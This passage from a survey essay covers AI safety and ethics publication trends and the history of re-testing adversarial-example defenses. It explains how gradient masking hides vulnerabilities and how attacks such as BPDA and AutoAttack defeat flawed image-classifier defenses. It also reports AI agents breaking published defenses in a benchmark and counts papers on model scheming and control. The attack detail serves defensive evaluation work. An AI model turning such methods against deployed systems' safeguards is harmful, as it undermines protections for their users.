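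As a result, the safety figures exclude nearly all the robustness research on photographs and handwritten digits. When a researcher switches from attacking CIFAR-10 models to writing jailbreaks, their new papers are counted under safety instead of robustness. Some of the growth in safety papers may come from robustness researchers who changed targets, but the counts can't show how much.

### What the safety papers study

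Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability has 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures) has 422, and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as intended, has 398. Another 127 papers deal with the adversarial robustness of language models and agents. These and the red-teaming papers are closely related to the older robustness field, and together they make up about a quarter of the safety papers.

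By contrast, Silva found only 28 papers on the dangers that dominate the public debate. Fourteen are about scheming and deception, in which a model hides what it is doing. Eleven test models for dangerous capabilities, two are about control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it can't be trusted) and one is about biological risk.

The count of 28 is probably too low. The model sorted each paper by its primary topic, so a paper on detecting deception from a network's internals may have been counted as interpretability. Silva also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities. But even if the true count were several times higher, it would be a small part of 2,182.

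The mix of safety papers at the main conferences has also changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other safety work grew. The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly the same, at six in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

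Safety researchers almost always measure models and rarely study people. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, which are scores computed by a program, compared with 69% of ethics papers. These scores need not come from a fixed benchmark, so their use alone doesn't show that the research is incremental. About 38% of safety papers examine a model's internals, and 21% design attacks. Studies of human participants appear in 1.1% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers, while audits appear in 0.4% of safety papers and 4.9% of ethics papers.

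Silva and Oduro argue that safety research overlooks racism, especially against black people, and they stated in advance which results would prove them wrong. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mention race, and none names black communities. This is partly because the definitions classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva therefore also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and only three described racial harm in safety terms. A paper may discuss race in its main text without mentioning it in the abstract.

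### Who publishes where, and with whom

In Silva's figures, about two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences, and the share at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. Some FAccT participants had worried that a separate conference might cut them off from the rest of computer science, but these figures don't show ethics researchers withdrawing. Research on race, one of the field's original concerns, is still largely outside the main tracks. The ethics conferences published 55% of it, though they publish only 2.5% of all the papers, and the four machine learning conferences published 30 such papers in six years.

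Few safety papers, by contrast, appeared at an ethics conference (63 of the 2,182). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, selected those that contained at least one of 216 typical safety or ethics terms, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then scored each paper by its terms, labelling it pure safety if it had only safety terms, pure ethics if it had only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

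In the resulting network, two authors are linked if they have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join authors of the same kind. Roytburg and Miller put it at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a link between the two communities counts once in the total but lowers the figures for both groups. Suppose that, of 100 links, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Then 83% of all links are within one community. Of the 64 links that involve a safety author, 47 (73%) are internal, and of the 53 that involve an ethics author, 36 (68%) are.

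The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the authors, and 51% of those who remained had a mixed record. Someone whose papers are all pure safety can't have written one with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, so every link between the two sides involves a mixed author. The result therefore depends on how the calculation treats mixed authors. Writing a paper together also makes two authors more likely to get the same label, because the label comes from the words in their papers. Roytburg and Miller found much less homophily when they shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this similarity, so the test can't separate it from a real preference for one's own side.

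Their other measures suggest a milder separation. Safety and ethics researchers are linked within five co-authorship steps in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The figure for two ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so they are slightly harder to connect with each other than with safety researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, compared with 53% in the shuffled networks, so the links depend on a few people only slightly more than they would by chance.

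So there is a divide, but its size is uncertain. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work, and the problem between robustness and security researchers was mainly that one group had not read the other's.

### Carlini's list and its successor

No comparable series exists for robustness in the main tracks. Silva's reliability class combines robustness with work on uncertainty and explanation, and the safety class includes only robustness work on language models and agents. The best long-running record is a list that Nicholas Carlini kept on his website of adversarial example papers from the preprint site arXiv.

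In November 2019 Carlini described the list as having more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the Waseda University research group that now continues the list. The list grew by an average of roughly 180 papers a month over almost six years.

The Waseda group trained a simple classifier on Carlini's entries. It weighs the words in each new preprint, estimates the probability that the paper belongs on the list, and includes it if the estimate is at least 40%. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers spanning less than a year, about 240 a month, with 226 in August alone. Research on adversarial examples has evidently not declined, even though language models now get most of the attention. One of the August papers is about helping self-driving cars read traffic signs under attack.

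The two parts of the series are not fully comparable, because a classifier now selects the papers. It ranks a paper from the original list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time. But adversarial example papers are a tiny fraction of all preprints, so even a low false positive rate could add a noticeable number of wrong entries. The rise from 180 to 240 may therefore not reflect real acceleration.

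The list also has no denominator. Preprints in general have multiplied since 2019, and they don't have to pass peer review. The list shows that many people work on adversarial examples, but not whether the main conferences accept a larger or smaller share of papers on the topic than before.

### A sample of fairness research

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collects 692 fairness papers from five research databases and the FAccT proceedings. Of these, 53 are from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. Taken at face value, these counts show that fairness research nearly tripled in four years, and that almost all of the growth happened by 2023.

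The 692 papers from all fields since 2015 must be a small sample, since Silva found 1,778 fairness papers at ten conferences over six years. One of the searches required the words "bias", "decision-making" and "systems" alongside a term for AI, and a typical NeurIPS paper about a fairness criterion need not contain all of them. Shrestha's group found further papers by following citations, which favors papers that have had time to collect them. This may undercount recent work and make the curve look flatter than it is.

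The sample is better suited to showing who does the research, which was its purpose. The first author was at an American institution in 48.7% of the papers, and in 58.3% of those on general methods and definitions. Half of the papers have nine citations or fewer, but a few famous papers account for most of the total and raise the average to 93.5. English-language databases probably exaggerate the American share, as Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a small and fairly uniform group seems to have written the definitions that researchers in medicine and other fields then borrow.

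### How definitions change the trend

Papers that two studies classified independently provide the clearest test of definitions. Silva found 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also labeled. Roytburg and Miller had labeled 2,091 of them as ethics, and Silva's model gave 81% of those the same label. They had labeled 1,882 as safety, but the model gave only 27% of those the same label. It classified 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the remaining 10% as ethics.

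Roytburg and Miller's counts differ from Silva's mainly because they used an older and broader idea of safety, which includes the robustness of any model. Over the whole period they found 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers, while Silva found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers. Their data also lack the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, so they miss much of the year with the most safety research.

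Under a still broader definition of safety research, the recent surge looks more like a continuation of earlier growth. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and their largest category was work on noisy data and outliers. A method that helps a classifier cope with mislabeled photographs counts as safety research under this definition. By the same definition, the field had been growing since 2016, and Silva's 34 papers from 2020 would be a small part of it.

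None of these definitions is wrong, but they suit different questions. Silva's narrower class is the most useful for comparing alignment with its precedents because it keeps image robustness from counting as both the precedent and the thing predicted. However, it still includes jailbreaks and other attacks on language models, which is a problem.

### Attention and progress

These counts measure how much attention a topic gets. If one group publishes a defense, another breaks it and a third repairs it, the count rises by three, but the field may have made no net progress.

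Citation counts are also inconclusive. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, divided the yearly growth in citations at seven conferences by the growth in papers. They write in their summary that influence did not keep pace with expansion, but their averages show citations growing faster than papers at all seven. Papers also collect citations for different reasons, such as being right, being wrong or providing a widely used dataset.

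Coakley and colleagues tried to measure quality more directly by checking whether papers share their code and data. The proportion of experimental papers with both code and data public rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this they estimate that other researchers could reproduce about 64% of the 2024 papers, up from 28% of the 2014 papers. The estimate uses success rates from an earlier attempt to repeat 22 studies by hand, which worked for six of the seven studies with code and data and five of the fifteen with data alone.

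## What happened when published defenses were tested again

A paper's results can be fully reproducible even when its conclusion is wrong. If a team tests its defense with a weak attack, anyone who runs the same code will get the same high robust accuracy. Finding the error requires testing the same model with a stronger attack. Researchers have re-tested defenses for image classifiers this way several times since 2018, and many that had passed peer review turned out to give little or no protection.

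### Gradient masking

The usual cause is gradient masking, a defect that makes the attack's search miss adversarial examples that still exist, so the model looks robust. A one-pixel image is enough to show how this works.

Suppose the pixel has the value x = 0.50 and the attacker may change it by at most 0.10. The loss is L(x) = x, and the model gives a wrong label whenever the loss is above 0.55. The slope of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the attacker knows that raising x will raise the loss. After six steps of 0.01, x reaches 0.56 and the model gives a wrong label.

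Now the defender adds a line of code that rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. The loss becomes a staircase:

- L(x) = 0.4 for x between 0.35 and 0.45
- L(x) = 0.5 for x between 0.45 and 0.55
- L(x) = 0.6 for x between 0.55 and 0.65

The rounding function is flat around x = 0.50, so its slope there is zero and projected gradient descent never moves the pixel. The test counts the picture as a success for the defense, but a pixel value of 0.56 still rounds to 0.6, and the model still misclassifies the picture.

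An attacker who suspects this has two easy ways around it. One is to ignore the slope and compare the loss at a few pixel values. The loss is 0.4 at 0.40 and 0.6 at 0.60, so raising the pixel value raises the loss. The other is to keep the rounding when running the model but leave it out when computing the slope. Rounding barely changes the pixel, so a slope of 1 is a good guess, and six steps are enough again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this second method as "backward pass differentiable approximation", or BPDA.

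Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defense randomly resizes each picture, the gradient changes with each random choice, so the attacker averages it over many choices. Other defenses send the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient nearly vanishes or explodes, and the attacker has to replace the chain with something simpler.

### Nine defenses from ICLR 2018

Athalye's group examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker and had no mathematical proof. One was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors did not call a defense. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The group defeated six of those completely and one partly, always within the threat model set in the original paper. The other two, adversarial training by Mądry's group and a close relative of it, held up.

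One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack, but adversarial examples made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should never do worse than one without it, so the paper's own results were a sign that the direct attack was too weak. The re-test cut accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

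Another team's defense randomly resized and padded images. The team had dismissed an attack that accounted for many of these random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye's group ran one, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Authors soon learned from this to try adaptive attacks on their own defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way by their authors rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The group then picked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, taking only one wherever several rested on the same idea, and reported results for every defense picked. They still defeated or weakened all thirteen. For twelve of the defenses, the original authors confirmed that the attacks worked.

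The table gives results from both re-tests where the accuracy before and after is comparable. Datasets and perturbation limits differ between rows.

| Defense | Re-test | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from altered or clean patches | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
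| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moving the picture toward a more typical one) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing the picture with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deleting and restoring pixels) with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
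| Adversarially trained detectors | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Some of the thirteen defenses don't fit in the table because their results were measured differently. One detector was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks but caught none when tested again. A defense for speech recognition forced the attacker to change the sound slightly more, by 46 units instead of 41 on a scale of 65,536.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The researchers who proposed the defenses had usually chosen the right kind of attack but run it badly. The team behind the diverse ensemble listed many attacks, but several were nearly identical, and the main ones ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps brought it to 10%, repeating the attack brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

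Other papers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. ME-Net used BPDA, following the 2018 re-test, but restarted the attack several times when it should have averaged the gradient over the defense's random choices. The paper on error-correcting codes plotted accuracy against the size of the perturbation and cited the falling curve as "crucial evidence" against gradient masking. But the curve actually showed gradient masking, because accuracy was still near 40% at a perturbation limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture gray and a model can only guess.

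The claim that "nearly all" the papers used adaptive attacks may be generous, since the group's notes on the individual papers list at least three of the thirteen without an explicit adaptive analysis. But carelessness doesn't explain every failure. Tramèr's group thought that the paper on adversarially trained detectors had done everything right, and at first expected the defense to survive. The flaw was subtle. The paper's attack tried to fool detectors that it didn't need to fool, which wasted part of the small change it could make to the input.

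### AutoAttack

Designing a good attack for each new defense takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a ready-made minimum test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, checks its progress at fixed points, and halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped rising. It then continues from the best point so far.
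- A second Auto-PGD uses a different loss, which is harder to mask.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so a staircase doesn't stop it.

The second loss is there because the usual one has a weakness. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single label. Croce and Hein therefore divided one difference between scores by another:

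DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets the nine most likely wrong classes one at a time.

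A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. The settings are the same for every model and dataset, so users can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. The variety of the attacks matters as much as their strength. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.5% with the usual loss but reduced it to zero with the new one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 scored lower than originally reported, and the other scored within 0.03 points of its reported figure. Thirteen lost more than ten points, including eight that lost more than thirty. The worst fell from 64% to zero on MNIST. Most of the others lost less than five points, so the typical defense in this wider sample still worked, though somewhat less well than reported. Results were worse for randomized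 models, which lost more than ten points in seven of nine tests.

AutoAttack can itself overestimate robustness. The k-winners-take-all network, a defense that deliberately breaks the loss into plateaus, kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A version of it kept only 0.16% under an attack that Tramèr's group designed for that defense. The group points out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a useless defense that happens to stop it. They agree with Croce and Hein that AutoAttack should be used in addition to an adaptive attack.

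### Evaluation rules

The re-testers also wrote down rules. Athalye and colleagues asked authors to state a threat model, make claims specific enough to test, release their code and trained model, and attack the finished defense with full knowledge of how it works. They added some sanity checks, which a reviewer can often apply just by reading the results:

- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
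- An attacker who knows the model should do better than one who doesn't.
- Raising the perturbation limit should make attacks succeed more often, up to 100% when there is no limit.
- Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses.

Carlini and colleagues included more items of this kind in their 2019 checklist but warned against following it blindly. They expected some completely ineffective defenses to pass every item, and they knew of strong defenses that failed some.

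Code became easier to get, but much of it is hard to run. Four of the nine ICLR papers had complete code available in 2018, while all thirteen teams in the 2020 re-test had released theirs or supplied it on request. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied defense papers with public code but could run the code of only 46, mostly because the rest needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Hardly anyone can check the other papers, though Carlini and colleagues stress that this doesn't make them wrong.

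### The Sabre case

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top security conferences, published Sabre, a defense that filters a picture before classifying it. The paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. It also reported about 92% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which no correct test could produce. On a speech dataset, the model was right 83.6% of the time without an attack and 95.7% of the time under one.

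Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found the cause in one line of code. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, but the code wrapped the filter in BPDA, a tool for defeating gradient masking, which here caused masking by replacing that gradient with a much worse one. Once Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3 fell below 5%, and then to zero with more attack steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it also fell to zero.

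The authors responded with three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them. The first rounded the pixels with a faulty function whose slope pointed away from the adversarial examples. The second rounded them to eight levels with a true step function, which has no slope, and appeared to keep 90% accuracy until Carlini skipped the rounding during the attack. Against the third, the standard attack raised accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the attack's direction, which cut accuracy to 4%.

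The authors' reply, which Carlini prints in full, shows how someone can follow a rule in name only. Sabre's paper claims robustness to adaptive attacks, but by "adaptive" the authors meant picking the most successful of several standard attacks for each image. They considered an attack designed for Sabre outside the scope of their work. They accepted the theory behind the result at 0.5 but replied that an attack might not find the perturbations in question, which is true but is also the definition of gradient masking.

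Carlini also gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the suspicious results, and it identified both problems. This was easier than reviewing the whole paper because he had chosen which results to show it, but the reviewers could see the same evidence. Carlini suspects that reviewers find a bold claim of near-perfect robustness more exciting than a gain of one point. He gives no data on this, but Sabre was the second defense with a visibly flawed evaluation that the conference had accepted in two years, even though its specialists were expected to recognize such flaws.

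### What survived

Adversarial training has held up well. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group only from 47% to 44%. The best CIFAR-10 model in the same test, which combined adversarial training with extra data, fell from 62.5% to 59.5%. Several newer defenses presented as the best available did worse than the Mądry group's model.

Adding another defense to adversarial training often lowered accuracy under attack. ME-Net with adversarial training ended at 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. This happens because adversarial training trains the model on the examples an attack finds. If the added defense masks the gradient, the attack finds only weak examples, and the model doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

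Certified defenses can prove that no attack within a set limit will succeed on a given picture, which testing with attacks cannot do. In the example with one pixel and no rounding, a limit of 0.04 would keep x between 0.46 and 0.54, so the loss could never pass 0.55 and no attack, known or unknown, could succeed. For a real network, a program can compute such ranges layer by layer. The ranges tend to widen along the way, so the proof may fail even for a safe picture. The share of pictures with both a correct label and a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

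An MNIST model in Croce and Hein's test had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. It was the most robust MNIST model they tested. But on CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations, certified defenses in 2020 were not competitive with adversarial training. A certified model is not necessarily safe, because the certificate covers only one kind of change, up to a set limit. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, an attack on certified defenses.

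Adversarial training has limits too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. The paper adds that no current defense combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

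### Re-testing in 2025 and 2026

AutoAdvExBench tested whether language models could take over the re-testing by giving AI agents 51 working implementations of published defenses. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of them (21%). An agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which presents them in simplified code. The agents struggled mainly with messy code, and none broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow.

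These agents date from early 2025, so the 21% is a poor guide to what newer ones can do. The breaks are also provisional, because the team sometimes used simplified versions of the defenses. Trying to break a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so a conference could easily afford to do this for every submission that comes with working code.

Researchers have also begun to examine the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that papers proposing new attacks compare them on different models, with different amounts of computation and sometimes with faulty code. An attack can also look strong at one perturbation limit and weak at another. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robust accuracy as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists untested assumptions that the field relies on. The top-ranked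 one is that a fixed set of attacks represents safety. If this is false, every ranking holds only until someone finds a better attack. The list is conjecture, but the k-winners-take-all result is an example of this problem.

### Which papers get a re-test

By early 2025, re-testing had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective. While building AutoAdvExBench, Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 1,652 papers that might propose or discuss a defense, so the known failures are about 2% of a very loose count. Nobody has re-tested a random sample of the rest.

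The failure rates differ mostly because the re-testers selected defenses differently. Athalye's group tested a whole category of defenses from one conference, and seven of nine failed. Tramèr's group chose thirteen defenses based on different ideas, which excluded most of the many minor variants of adversarial training, and all thirteen failed. Croce and Hein included many of those variants, and about a quarter of their 49 models lost more than ten points. Publishing habits also affect the rates, because researchers seldom get credit for breaking a single defense. They tend to collect several failures in one paper, and a failed attempt to break a defense may never be published. Failure is also easier to establish than robustness, because one successful attack refutes a claim that no number of failed attacks could prove.

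The re-tests show that peer review let many bad defenses through, so acceptance at a leading conference was weak evidence that a defense worked. Some of the errors were visible in the submitted results, and reviewers who knew the sanity checks could have caught them. But the main conferences also published the corrections. ICML accepted the re-test of the ICLR 2018 defenses that same year. In 2020, ICML accepted AutoAttack and NeurIPS accepted the paper on the thirteen defenses.

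## The RobustBench leaderboard and its scores since 2020

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench in 2020 so that one team would measure all new defenses the same way, as each came out, instead of leaving errors to be found by occasional re-tests.

Before RobustBench, NeurIPS hosted competitions in 2017 and 2018, but each had a deadline and captured only the best defenses at the time. The RobustML website asked researchers to submit attacks on published defenses, but too few did. Researchers also kept testing new attacks on the same few public models, and Croce's group suspected that some attacks had become tailored to those models. The group therefore published a library of downloadable models alongside the leaderboard. It had more than 80 models by the time of their paper, and anyone could test a new attack on all of them.

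### Entry rules and scoring

Croce's group scores each model itself with AutoAttack instead of copying the authors' figures. It runs AutoAttack's four attacks in turn, trying each one only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

A fixed test is useful only for models on which it works, so the group excludes three kinds of classifier:

- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their input.
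- Models with a random component, which can give the same picture different labels on different runs.
- Models that solve an optimization problem every time they classify a picture, because computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

These rules would have kept out several of the defenses that failed in 2018, including random resizing and padding. The group makes an exception for models with provable guarantees. It concedes that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes help, but it preferred a reliable ranking to an open one. It promised to relax the rules if someone finds a standard way to test the excluded models.

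AutoAttack's score is not final, even for models that meet the rules. AutoAttack flags its own result when it looks unreliable, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard then shows the AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. For the top model of 2021, the two figures were 66.58% and 66.56%, a difference of two images.

The gap can be larger. Bunzel gives 75.28% under AutoAttack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which uses a method called MeanSparse to modify a network after training. The model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their code gives 73.10% for what appears to be the same model, which moves it down to second place. Neither source explains the difference, but a stronger attack is the likely reason, because the list also uses the lower of two figures for other models. All four MeanSparse models in the list's CIFAR-10 and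 CIFAR-100 tables score slightly below an ordinary network of the same architecture, as one would expect if the modification weakened AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

### Where the gains came from

The table below shows the record scores for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The scores up to 2020 come from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, and the later ones come from two model lists by Croce and colleagues. The years are publication years, but the scores come from later tests.

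| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training by Mądry's group |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 84.92% | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy, with the same architecture |
| 2019 | 54.92% | 87.11% | Pre-training on other images |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabeled photographs |
| 2020 | 60.04% | 88.25% | Perturbing the network's weights during training, with extra data |
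| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A much larger network, with extra data |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | New ways of altering the training images, with extra data |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | Better synthetic images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | A modified architecture |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | A larger network and more synthetic images |

Most of these models differed from earlier ones in several ways, so the cleanest comparisons are between models from the same paper. In the paper behind the 65.87% record, the same large network reached 57.14% without extra data, and a smaller network reached 62.76% with it. Extra data therefore added almost nine points there, and the larger network about three.

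Ensembles, which combine several networks, have never held the record. One made of three networks scored 51.56% in 2020, well behind the leaders. Later ensembles pair a robust network with an ordinary one, mainly to recover accuracy on clean images. The best of them scores 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% under attack.

The record rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and October 2020, and by less than eight from then to the summer of 2024. Clean accuracy rose too, so the later gains did not come from lowering it. The leaderboard seems to have had little activity since 2024, as Bunzel's catalogue from July 2026 has no newer CIFAR-10 model for this threat model.

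Researchers still use the format. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an add-on for adversarially trained networks and tests it with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One of the networks it tests, WideResNet-34-10, has the same architecture as the 2018 entry. The paper reports the best results among the add-ons it compares, but this does not necessarily mean progress toward the leaderboard record.

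### When a gain is too small to count

The two records from 2023 differ by 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test images. Another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. For a score p on n images, the standard error measures how much luck of this kind to expect:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7107 × 0.2893/10,000) ≈ 0.0045

That is 0.45 points, more than the gap between the models. The increase from 71.07% to 73.71% is 264 images, much too large to explain this way.

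But both models were tested on the same photographs, so the standard error of a single score is not quite the right measure for the 38 images. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better, and the uncertainty in the difference is roughly the square root of the number of such images.

The leaderboard shows only total scores, so it isn't enough to tell whether a newer model's lead of 38 images over an older one is luck. That depends on how many images the models disagree on. If they disagree on 300, with the newer model right on 169 and the older one on 131, the uncertainty in the difference is about 17, and the newer model is probably better. If they disagree on 2,000, split 1,019 to 981, the uncertainty is about 45, and the lead could easily be luck. Finding out which case applies would require downloading both models and recording the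 result for each image.

Even this comparison accounts only for the choice of test images. Retraining the older network from a different random start could also change its score slightly.

### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

The 2024 record comes from a study of how far the usual recipe can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic pictures it is:

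L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. As both grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, but E remains. With worse pictures, B and E change, so the loss levels off at a higher value.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had used. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old network of 267 million. A larger run then set the record of 73.71%.

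Bartoldson's group predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation they used to set their record.

Such a long extrapolation deserves suspicion. It assumes the same family of networks and the same kind of training throughout, and two versions of the fit give somewhat different values for E. A better algorithm could change the curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs one. Still, the study does show fairly convincingly that more computation alone won't close the gap.

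The group also asked why there should be a ceiling. Three of its members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the group's best model got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly matched its label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human reviewers made the same wrong guess as the network, because the attack had changed the image into a recognizable picture of something else. If people would get every other attacked image right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

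Croce's group chose the 8/255 limit on the understanding that the correct label would still apply after any permitted change. But attacks on a strong model evidently make the label wrong for about 7% of the test images. Excluding those images raises the record model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the human average is then 96.5%.

The panel was only three people from the research team, and they knew what the study was about. Their task was also easier than the network's, since the attack had searched for changes that would fool the network, not them. Even so, some of the gap between 74% and 100% probably comes from faults in the benchmark, which no defense can remove.

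### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A robustness paper normally reports its model's clean accuracy but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary model. Bunzel's VanillaBench adds this comparison for all 186 models in four RobustBench rankings. The rankings' datasets include CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. Rankings that use the ℓ₂ norm limit the combined size of all the changes to an image instead of the largest change.

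| Ranking | Models | Average clean accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ norm | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also use better architectures. It is approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published figure for the same architecture and used one for a related architecture. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points instead of 17.5.

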